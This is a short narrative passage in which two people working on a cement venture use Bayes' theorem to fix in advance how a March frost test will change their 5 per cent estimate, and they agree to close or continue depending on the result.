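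An independent laboratory will finish a frost test in March. If the cement is eventually going to succeed, they think it has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and if not, a 40 per cent chance. Bayes' theorem then gives

after a pass: (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4) = about 11 per cent

after a fail: (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.6) = about 1 per cent

They write both figures down in January. The chance of a pass is 42.5 per cent, and the average of the two figures, weighted by how likely each result is, is the 5 per cent they started with. If she had planned to raise her estimate after a pass and explain away a fail, she would have been expecting the test to make her more hopeful on average, which no test can do if its results are interpreted honestly.

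They also agree to run the test once. If the cement fails, they will close the company. If it passes, they will carry on until the end of the following year and then close unless a manufacturer has agreed to try the cement in a working kiln. He asks his new employer to wait until March.
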